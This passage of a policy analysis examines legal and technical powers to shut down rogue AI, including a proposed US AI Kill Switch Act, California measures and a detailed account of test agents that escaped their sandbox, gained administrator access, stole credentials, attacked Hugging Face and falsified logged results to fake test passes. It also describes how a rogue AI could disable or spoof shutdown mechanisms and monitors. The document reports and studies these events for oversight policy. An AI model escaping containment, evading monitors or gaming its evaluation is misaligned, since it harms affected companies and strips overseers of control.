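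In Japan, an independent commission normally has to approve each operation beforehand. If there is no time, officials can act first and inform the commission afterwards. When the server is abroad, they must consult the foreign minister, whose ministry can consider whether the operation is lawful and whether to ask the host government first. Japanese officials have pointed to necessity as a possible justification for such operations.

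Japan's law was written with human hackers in mind, but the police power depends mainly on the danger a server poses, so it may also work against a rogue AI. The law settles in advance who decides, who checks the decision, and whether the officers who carry it out are breaking Japanese law. It would not bind Brazil, so an officer could act with full authority under Japanese law and still cause a diplomatic crisis.

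Other countries could copy the arrangement, and it would work better if they also agreed to accept one another's operations under fixed conditions. For example, two allies might each let the other delete a confirmed rogue copy from a server, with immediate notice, but not shut down a building.

### What the United States and China agreed

An agreement of that kind between the United States and China would be especially valuable because their companies develop most of the leading models. The two countries have not reached one, but the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

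Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks.

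The channel is therefore the most concrete result, and its main use is to prevent misunderstandings. If an American company's AI attacked Chinese banks, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack before Beijing decided how to respond. But the channel does not oblige either government to shut anything down, or allow either to act on the other's servers. It also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

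The two governments would also need to agree on when to use it. Gomez and Machado propose that stolen model weights and a developer's loss of control should trigger an international alert immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short and no single organisation can see everything. The proposal is sensible, but it would require a government to tell its main rival that one of its own companies has lost a valuable model, and roughly where it might be found. Either government might be tempted to spend a few days trying to recover the model on its own before raising the alert.

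## What would the proposed kill-switch laws change?

Several US bills from 2026 would create emergency powers designed for AI, usually called "kill switches". The term covers both a technical means of stopping an AI system quickly and a legal power to order its use. Anthropic already had the technical means in June 2026, when it withdrew two models within hours, but the government had to rely on export-control law to order the withdrawal.

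### Where a switch can go

Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses these systems as a model for AI. It describes several levels at which someone could interrupt an AI system, from the chips and buildings that run it to the software and communications links that let it act.

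Each level has its own "intervention owners", the people with technical control of the switch. They may not be the people who built or own the AI. A carrier can block an internet address and a data-centre operator can unplug a rack, whether or not the model's developer agrees.

A switch at any level can be narrow or broad. On a network, defenders might temporarily block one address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, they might disconnect one chip or the whole site. A data-centre operator who knows which chips the AI is using can act almost as precisely as the developer could. This qualifies the escalation ladder of Colgan and colleagues, in which measures generally become broader as control moves away from the developer.

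The right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the criminal's address, restricting access to the model or disconnecting particular chips. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination. Before issuing an order, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A law can specify in advance whom to contact, but officials would still have to locate the AI during the incident.

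### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the most detailed federal proposal, would make certain companies maintain a technical kill switch and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The Act covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

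- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It makes the system available to others, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A lawyer named Bhargava told TechTarget that few companies would reach the revenue threshold, which should reassure ordinary businesses that use AI. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a laboratory that had spent billions of dollars on a model and not yet sold anything would be exempt. The Secretary could correct this when updating the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the Act requires within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

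Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down completely. The Secretary would have 90 days to write the detailed rules and would have to consider requiring gentler options, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary's power to give orders depends on a "covered incident", which can be any of four things:

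- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

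If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The company must then preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed, which the department must verify.

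A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its being issued. The Act does not forbid the court to suspend the order while it considers the case, though judges might be reluctant to do so in an emergency.

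Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company that just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the maximum fine would be more than fourteen times that amount. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, which is still a strong reason to comply. The department can impose a fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing, but it can also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

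The Act also exempts a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose kill switch failed in a real emergency might owe nothing if it repaired the switch a few weeks later. This exception is sensible for minor reporting errors but not for the switch itself, particularly because the Act doesn't explicitly require companies to test it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* identifies untested controls as one of the main weaknesses of the current proposals.

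### Must officials wait for harm?

An order requires a finding that an incident has already occurred. If officials had good evidence that an AI was about to escape, but the AI had not yet done anything on the list, the bill would give them no power to act. The bill mentions "a credible risk of a covered incident" only when describing the gradual measures that companies might have to be able to take.

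This is less restrictive than it sounds, because three of the four kinds of incident require no minimum level of harm. An AI that hid its escape preparations from a monitoring system would already have caused a covered incident. Officials would struggle to prove this, however, because successful concealment leaves little evidence.

The same breadth could also make orders too easy to issue. AI agents quite often do things nobody intended, and an agent that ignored an instruction while managing a hospital's appointments might qualify. If such incidents are common, the Secretary could nearly always find one to justify an order against a large developer. The proportionality requirement would then be the main legal limit on what the order could demand.

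Some dangers would fall outside the definition. If people stole a model's weights, the theft would not be a covered incident until the stolen model did something on the list. The jailbreak that led to the June 2026 order probably would not have qualified either, because the worry was that people would misuse the model. The Act does not change export-control law, so officials could respond to another jailbreak as they did in June.

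Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is far too long for an AI that copies itself. If the number of copies doubled daily, one copy would become 32,768 in that time. Officials could act sooner if they heard about the incident from someone else, but the developer will often be the first to know. California's existing AI safety law, SB 53, also allows 15 days for most incidents, but requires a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Congress could adopt the same 24-hour rule.

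### A hosted model that misbehaves

The Act would work best against an AI that runs only on its developer's servers. Suppose a customer's agent, built on a hosted model, starts hacking into water companies and ignores the customer's instructions to stop. The department could order the developer to suspend the customer's account. If other customers' agents did the same, the department could order the developer to stop the model altogether.

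Most developers would probably shut down a rogue model without an order. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that advanced models should never be deployed "without a reliable off switch". Developers of hosted models usually have one already. The power to order a shutdown would matter most if a developer disputed the danger or hesitated to give up the revenue.

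An order might also give a willing developer an answer to angry customers. But the Act, unlike the Defense Production Act, does not protect companies that obey its orders from customers' lawsuits. Adding that protection would make it easier for a company's lawyers to agree quickly.

### An escape that begins in a test

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. But the bill might not cover the incident its supporters cite most often.

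Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out two ways the Act may not fit the OpenAI breach. A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), and OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation. The Act also applies to systems that companies offer to others, but the evaluation used a model that OpenAI had not released. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the mismatch.

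The lack of a release is probably the smaller problem. If each model had to earn $500 million in the previous calendar year, no new model would be covered in its first year, and developers often replace their models sooner than that. So a court would be more likely to apply the revenue test to all of the company's large AI systems together. OpenAI would then qualify because of the models it sells, and an order could also cover an unreleased one.

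The exclusion for testing is harder to get around. The government could argue that red-teaming, as the Act defines it, happens in a "controlled environment", and that an agent attacking another company has left that environment. But the Act does not define "other structured testing", and a company could reply that its evaluation was still running. It could add that the agent was pursuing a goal it had been given in the evaluation, as OpenAI's evaluation had prompted the models to pursue "advanced exploitation".

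The government has the better argument, because the exclusion only makes sense for behaviour that stays inside the test. Without the exclusion, developers would have to report the failures that they run tests to find. But officials shouldn't have to rely on a disputed reading during an emergency. Congress could exclude only conduct that remains within the controlled environment. The Secretary could not make this change, because the annual updates apply to the definitions of companies and systems, not the definition of incidents.

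The gap matters because laboratories test their newest models on dangerous tasks, often before adding all the safeguards for public release. European and British proposals have a similar gap for unreleased models.

### Copies on other people's machines

The Act would do least against an AI that had left its developer's servers, because every order goes to a covered company and the Act lists only actions that a company can take on systems it controls. In CSET's terms, the Act gives officials authority over one intervention owner, while carriers, data-centre operators and utilities still control the means of intervening at the other levels.

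In Colgan and colleagues' invented case, the mid-sized firm running the agent would not meet the revenue threshold, and neither the colocation operator nor the electricity company sells access to the model. The developer might be a covered company, but it had licensed the model for private use and could not switch off the firm's copy. The Secretary could therefore find that a covered incident had occurred but be unable to order anyone who could stop the agent to do so.

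The developer might be able to help in other ways. Under the Act, an order "may include" the listed actions, so the Secretary could arguably require others, such as telling defenders how to recognise the model's traffic or which hardware it needs. A court might disagree, so a clearer duty to assist would be useful.

Officials might also use the power simply because they had it. If the escaped copies no longer depended on the developer, ordering it to shut down its public service would harm millions of customers without stopping the AI. The order would make sense only if the hosted copies were helping the escaped ones or seemed likely to behave the same way.

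A law that dealt with escaped copies would need to cover, at least briefly, whoever controls the machines running them. It would be much more intrusive, because it would apply to companies that had no part in creating the AI. Congress could limit the law to confirmed copies, require the narrowest effective measure and pay innocent owners for their losses.

### Other federal proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues list Lieu and Moran's Act, Senate bill S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, as proposals to require kill switches. They note that only some of the recent proposals would also let officials order a shutdown. Requiring a switch helps when a developer wants to stop its AI but can't, but not when the developer is able to stop it and refuses.

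According to *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (Mark, 2026), the Senate in September blocked an attempt by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to speed up a bill requiring emergency switches in advanced AI systems. Such attempts usually need every senator's agreement, so one failure is weak evidence of how a normal vote would go.

Senate negotiators were also working on a broader draft that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models. Blocking a model before release would avoid some of the problems of recalling it, but would not stop a model that had already escaped from the laboratory.

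None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Lieu and Moran's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, when unpassed bills expire and have to be reintroduced. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the House and Lieu becomes chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest position in the party's House leadership.

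### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed a kill-switch bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down fully. The duty would have applied only to copies under the developer's control. Officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court for one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

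Two years later, after a series of rogue-AI incidents, Newsom revived parts of the vetoed bill in an executive order of 18 September, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations that would require companies to have verified procedures for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

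| Measure | When could officials order a shutdown? | Who could order it? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After finding that a covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | In committee |
| California's order of 18 September | It creates no such power | Nobody | In force |
| California's November recommendations | In an emergency | State officials | Not law |
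| SB 1047 (2024) | It created no direct power | A court, if the attorney general sued | Vetoed |

The Californian plan is in one respect better suited to an AI's escape from a laboratory, because it covers training and development as well as released products. Much would depend on how legislators defined an emergency. They could include imminent danger, whereas the federal bill requires that something has already happened.

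California has unusual influence because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. A state order could require a company to take a model offline everywhere, even if the servers were in Virginia. The company might challenge the order by arguing that one state cannot switch off a service for the whole country.

Congress could also prevent California from acting. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan House bill, would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list covers the reporting duties that would alert officials, but it does not obviously cover a shutdown power. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that are more protective. Lieu has said he would reject a federal law that stopped states from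 going further.

### Could someone attack the switch?

A mechanism for stopping an AI quickly could also be misused to stop an AI that should keep running. A hostile government could use it to disrupt a country's businesses. A rogue AI could forge a shutdown order against another company's model while defenders were using that model to search for the rogue AI's copies. The rogue AI might also disable its own switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that people have already caught AI models trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the switch.

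The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, as its title suggests. It describes a scenario in which an AI attacks power and air traffic systems and changes the passwords on its own servers, and dismisses it as science fiction that makes for bad policy. That position became harder to defend after the Hugging Face break-in, although no AI had done anything as destructive.

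The main reply is that the Act would add fewer vulnerabilities than its name suggests, because companies can already turn off their own hosted models. Officials would send an order for the company's staff to carry out, rather than operate a remote switch themselves. If an order looks suspicious, staff can telephone the department first, and that short delay should be compatible with the duty to act as soon as practicable.

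The danger would increase if companies automated the process to make it faster. They could reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve a shutdown and by keeping the controls where the model's own accounts cannot access them. Unlike the proposed British amendment, the Act does not require a secure channel between the department and the company, though adding one would cost little.

### Abuse and false alarms

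Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls it "dangerously unclear" who would use these powers, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about the first two but less clear about the third, because its triggers are broad and it sets no standard of evidence for the Secretary's finding.

An official might invent or exaggerate an incident to punish a company or win concessions from it. This worry is realistic, because a judge found the Pentagon's 2026 measures against Anthropic unlawful. An honest official might also be wrong. If a false alarm closed a service for the seven days that reconsideration can take, a company earning $50 billion a year from that service would lose about $960 million in revenue, and its customers might lose more.

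The June order shows how the government can act without a written shutdown law. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado criticizes the government for presenting its evidence verbally and ending the dispute through private letters. Maldonado would give companies written notice, time to respond and fix the problem, and a way to appeal. Congress could improve on the June procedure without creating new powers by limiting what officials can do under existing ones.

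Letting a company respond before an order takes effect is reasonable for a jailbreak that the developer can patch, but it could be disastrous if an AI is spreading. The Act therefore makes companies comply first and contest the order afterward. That is right for an emergency, but the later checks are weak. The Secretary who gave the order decides whether to reconsider it, the required report to Congress has no deadline, and the order has no expiry date.

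An automatic expiry would help without slowing anyone down. For example, an order could lapse after seven days unless the Secretary renewed it with written findings, and a judge could review any renewal. Officials who were right could easily extend an order, but they couldn't bluff for long without having to produce evidence. Narrow orders would also limit the harm from honest mistakes, since wrongly suspending a dozen accounts does far less damage than withdrawing a model.

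### Services that depend on the model

Even a justified shutdown can harm people who rely on the AI. Maldonado cites British lawmakers who noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable in June. Maldonado expects careful buyers to respond by splitting their work among several suppliers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also raises concerns about whether businesses could keep operating after a shutdown order.

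The Act partly addresses this. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The Secretary might also require companies to be able to move essential customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which would be much less disruptive than a blackout. But an earlier version might share the fault that caused the emergency, and a different company's model might not be ready to take over a hospital's work.

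The provision on orders is weaker. It requires the Secretary to act in proportion to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but does not mention the harm the order itself would do. A dangerous incident could therefore seem to justify a drastic order even if a narrower one would work nearly as well. Congress could require the Secretary to choose the least disruptive measure likely to be effective, much as the failed 2010 cybersecurity bill would have done.

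According to TechTarget, some companies are already adding terms similar to kill switches to their contracts with AI suppliers. These terms can let a customer stop an agent that misbehaves on the customer's own systems, but they don't help if the supplier has to switch everything off.

### Models that the law cannot recall

A developer cannot recall a model whose weights are public, even if ordered to. Maldonado argues that a shutdown power works fully only on hosted models with closed weights, and that using it often would push customers towards Chinese open-weight models that no American authority can switch off. On this view, the law would give the companies that are hardest to supervise an advantage over those that are easiest to supervise.

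Lieu's answer, in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), is that advanced closed-weight models are already hacking other companies without authorisation. This is a good reason to act on closed models, but it will become less reassuring as models with published weights gain the same abilities.

The Act might also discourage American companies from publishing their models' weights. A covered company must be able to shut down its technology, but it could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The Secretary would have to decide whether the duty applied to those copies. If it did, companies would probably have to stop publishing their most powerful models. Otherwise, a company could avoid much of the law by publishing its models.

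Maldonado proposes that before restricting a closed model, the government should show that open or foreign models cannot already do the same thing. The test makes sense when the worry is misuse, because a criminal who loses one model can use another. But applying it to a rogue AI would be a mistake. An agent attacking a hospital should be stopped even if other models have the same abilities, because those models are not attacking the hospital.

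For published weights, Maldonado would put any required evaluation before release, while the developer still has the only copy. The AI Kill Switch Act includes no power to block a release, so this would require a different law, such as the broader draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September.

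## How long do detection and decision take in practice?

Responding to a rogue AI has four stages: detecting the problem, attributing it to a particular system, authorising a countermeasure and carrying it out. Attribution and authorisation make up the decision delay. The most detailed public measurements come from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Both companies later published timelines that are exact to the minute in places.

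Unlike in a full escape, the models ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout the incident. The company could therefore stop them once it knew what they were doing, but it did not know for more than eleven days.

### Warnings that came too early to be believed

OpenAI's technical report traces the problem to May, when agents in training that were supposed to work alone began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied their software packages. On 26 May they used the same server to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the notes or what they meant.

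In late June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and many of those may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

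A week later, the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the server. Investigators found that the agents had given themselves administrator powers. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet again.

Detection worked in a narrow sense, because a tool flagged the behaviour within a day of the agents first gaining administrator access. People then examined the evidence and decided to carry on. OpenAI now accepts that some of these early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

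### How Hugging Face ended the attack

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored so that they could fake a pass. The investigation stopped at 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response, so the timing of that response comes from the companies' own accounts.

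On 10 July, the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. At 04:38 the next morning they extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the agents' last action at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut their network access. The company had therefore needed just under 58 hours from the first theft of secrets to stop the attack.

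According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts detected the intrusion. The company did not say at what hour this happened. According to noze, several security tools had produced signals, but nobody gave the alerts the priority they deserved, so nobody connected them during the attack. Most of the attack also fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

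The agents were hard to spot partly because they sent instructions and stolen data through ordinary public websites. A company that blocks traffic to suspicious addresses would have had no reason to block these sites.

Hugging Face may also have been lucky, because the attack was already weakening when the company cut it off. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, and could not say why. By noze's figures, the number of recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day. An attack that was still growing could have done far more damage in 58 hours.

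### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model it was or whose. OpenAI contacted it as a customer the next day to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still attacking the company's own research systems. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, took control of a machine outside their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them), and created a new administrator account.

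On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because somebody had used them in the attack, and OpenAI realised that its agents were the attackers (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

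Each company had part of the evidence. If they had compared it when OpenAI first made contact on 17 July, they might have found the connection three days earlier, before the agents took over part of OpenAI's research systems.

Stopping the test runs did not shut down every copy of the models behind the attack. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but six days later it found one more version still running and shut that down too. Finding every known copy took ten days from the first stop, even though OpenAI owned the computers and had full authority to search them. Defenders looking for hidden copies on other people's machines would have a much harder task.

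### Did law or fear of disruption slow anyone?

The law does not seem to have delayed either company. Hugging Face could cut off its own network, revoke its credentials and rebuild its machines without anyone's permission, and OpenAI could stop its own tests without a court order. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems before the two security teams connected.

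But Hugging Face could not stop the models themselves. If OpenAI had refused to help, Hugging Face would have had to go to court, and could not lawfully have broken into OpenAI's computers. Each company owned the machines it had to act on, and both wanted the attack to end, so the incident provides little evidence about how long defenders would need to overcome a legal obstacle.

Private rules did hinder Hugging Face's analysis of more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. It called this "the asymmetry problem", since the attacker was bound by no usage policy. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own hardware, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The delay was therefore probably short, but a company with no alternative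 model ready could lose much more time. AI developers could help by approving trusted incident responders in advance.

Fear of disruption is harder to rule out, because OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, or why it resumed testing so soon after the server crashed. Stopping a test would have inconvenienced some researchers, but no hospital or customer depended on it. The staff seem more likely to have underestimated the danger than to have thought a pause would be too disruptive.

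OpenAI later accepted far more disruption than stopping one test in June would have caused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports the training pause, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning its models write while they work, but it was not running them on the ExploitGym tests. Fortune quotes the company as saying it had closely watched only its "highest risk workloads". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the magazine that closely tracking agents' logs was elementary.

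OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

According to OpenAI, the new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the company had improved the monitors by studying this incident, so they may do less well against behaviour nobody has seen before.

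The monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified the recorded result of a command in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents were trying to deceive the test's automated scorer, and METR found only small-scale examples. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. But METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, so OpenAI's assurance may be too broad.

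OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of staff deciding to intervene. The output also stops if Control Room fails.

Execution is therefore very short compared with the steps before it. If notification and review each took the full 30 minutes, the whole process would last an hour and 35 seconds, and the halt would take about 1% of that time. On 19 July, even an instant halt would not have helped until somebody decided to use it.

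A kill switch must be reliable as well as fast. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September another OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering, and the company's kill switch failed. Control Room is supposed to be more reliable, but it covers only OpenAI's research systems, so it could not stop a copy running on someone else's server.

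Removing the human decision is the obvious way to save more time. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if the staff it pages do not respond, and the company eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that a training job already halts automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

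### What false alarms would cost

An automatic system will sometimes stop a model that was doing nothing wrong. Whether this matters depends mostly on what the model was being used for.

Suppose a training run costs $2 million a day, so a false alarm that paused it for half an hour would waste about $42,000. Suppose also that a real escape would do $100 million of damage and that the pause would avert half of it. Under the break-even rule, the pause is worthwhile if the probability that an alarm is real exceeds $42,000 / $50 million, or about 0.08%. The company should accept the automatic pause even if 999 out of every 1,000 alarms were false.

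The same calculation gives a higher threshold for a product with many customers. A service that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $2.9 million every half hour, which raises the threshold to nearly 6%, before counting any harm to the customers. An automatic stop is therefore easy to justify for research but much harder for a model that hospitals are using.

The number of alarms also matters because people get used to them. If a company ran 100,000 jobs a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would face ten false alarms a day. After a few months, they might glance at the next one and dismiss it, much as OpenAI's staff let the run continue in June. An automatic pause guards against this because the job stays stopped until somebody has looked at it properly. Staff might still make the monitor less sensitive to reduce the false alarms.

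An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose. A rogue AI that knew what behavior the monitors looked for might imitate that behavior on another company's systems to halt the models searching for the rogue AI. Similarly, Control Room is designed to halt all of OpenAI's research models if it fails, so anyone who could crash it would stop them all at once. Halting on failure is still the right choice for models under test, but defenders who rely on AI should run their own models under a separate halt system.

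### Officials who do not know whom to blame

Hugging Face could cut the agents off without knowing whose they were. A government facing a deadlier attack might find it much harder to do the same, as RAND learned from its "Robot Insurgency" exercise. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

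The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. As the president's advisers, the players preferred different responses depending on whom they suspected:

- If China had done it, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
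- If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A wrong guess would waste time and could turn the most useful partner into an enemy.

Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Hugging Face's decision to cut network access was a small example of the same approach. Governments could authorise such measures without waiting for investigators to establish who was responsible.

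In all four runs, players questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of computer-controlled machinery. They would have preferred to switch off only the riskiest systems but did not know which ones those were, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors instead. They also did not know what side effects their emergency measures would have on the economy and society.

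When the players could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards aggressive preventive action, even if it was disruptive. An official in that position might order a broad shutdown sooner than the evidence justified.

The exercise does not measure how long detection or decision would take. RAND wrote the week between the two turns into the script, and the organisers told the players who was responsible. A week after cutting off the agents that had attacked it, Hugging Face learned whose they were, but the matching interval is a coincidence and does not validate the script. A decision reached within a two-hour session also would not show that a real government could decide in two hours. RAND plans further runs, and could learn more by making players work out the cause from evidence and timing how long they take.

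### Who declares the emergency?

In RAND's 2025 report on emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues want governments to agree with developers on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it. Developers would write procedures for escalating a problem and rehearse them regularly. Governments would consider requiring companies to report incidents and would protect employees who raise concerns.

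None of the report's main recommendations names the person or agency that should declare an emergency. Clear criteria would help, but someone still has to decide whether an incident meets them. Officials who are unsure whose job that is have a good reason to wait for someone else to act.

OpenAI has promised that its new internal plan will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, who may stop or isolate a system, who informs the victims, and who approves a restart. A government could adopt the same list. A sensible rule would let a developer's on-call engineer stop the company's own jobs immediately, and would require a formal declaration only for measures that affect other people's machines.

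Reporting rules matter because officials cannot declare an emergency they don't know about. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face two days after the alert of 19 July, well within the 15 days that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow. But the attack had ended eight days before the disclosure.

### Which stage takes longest?

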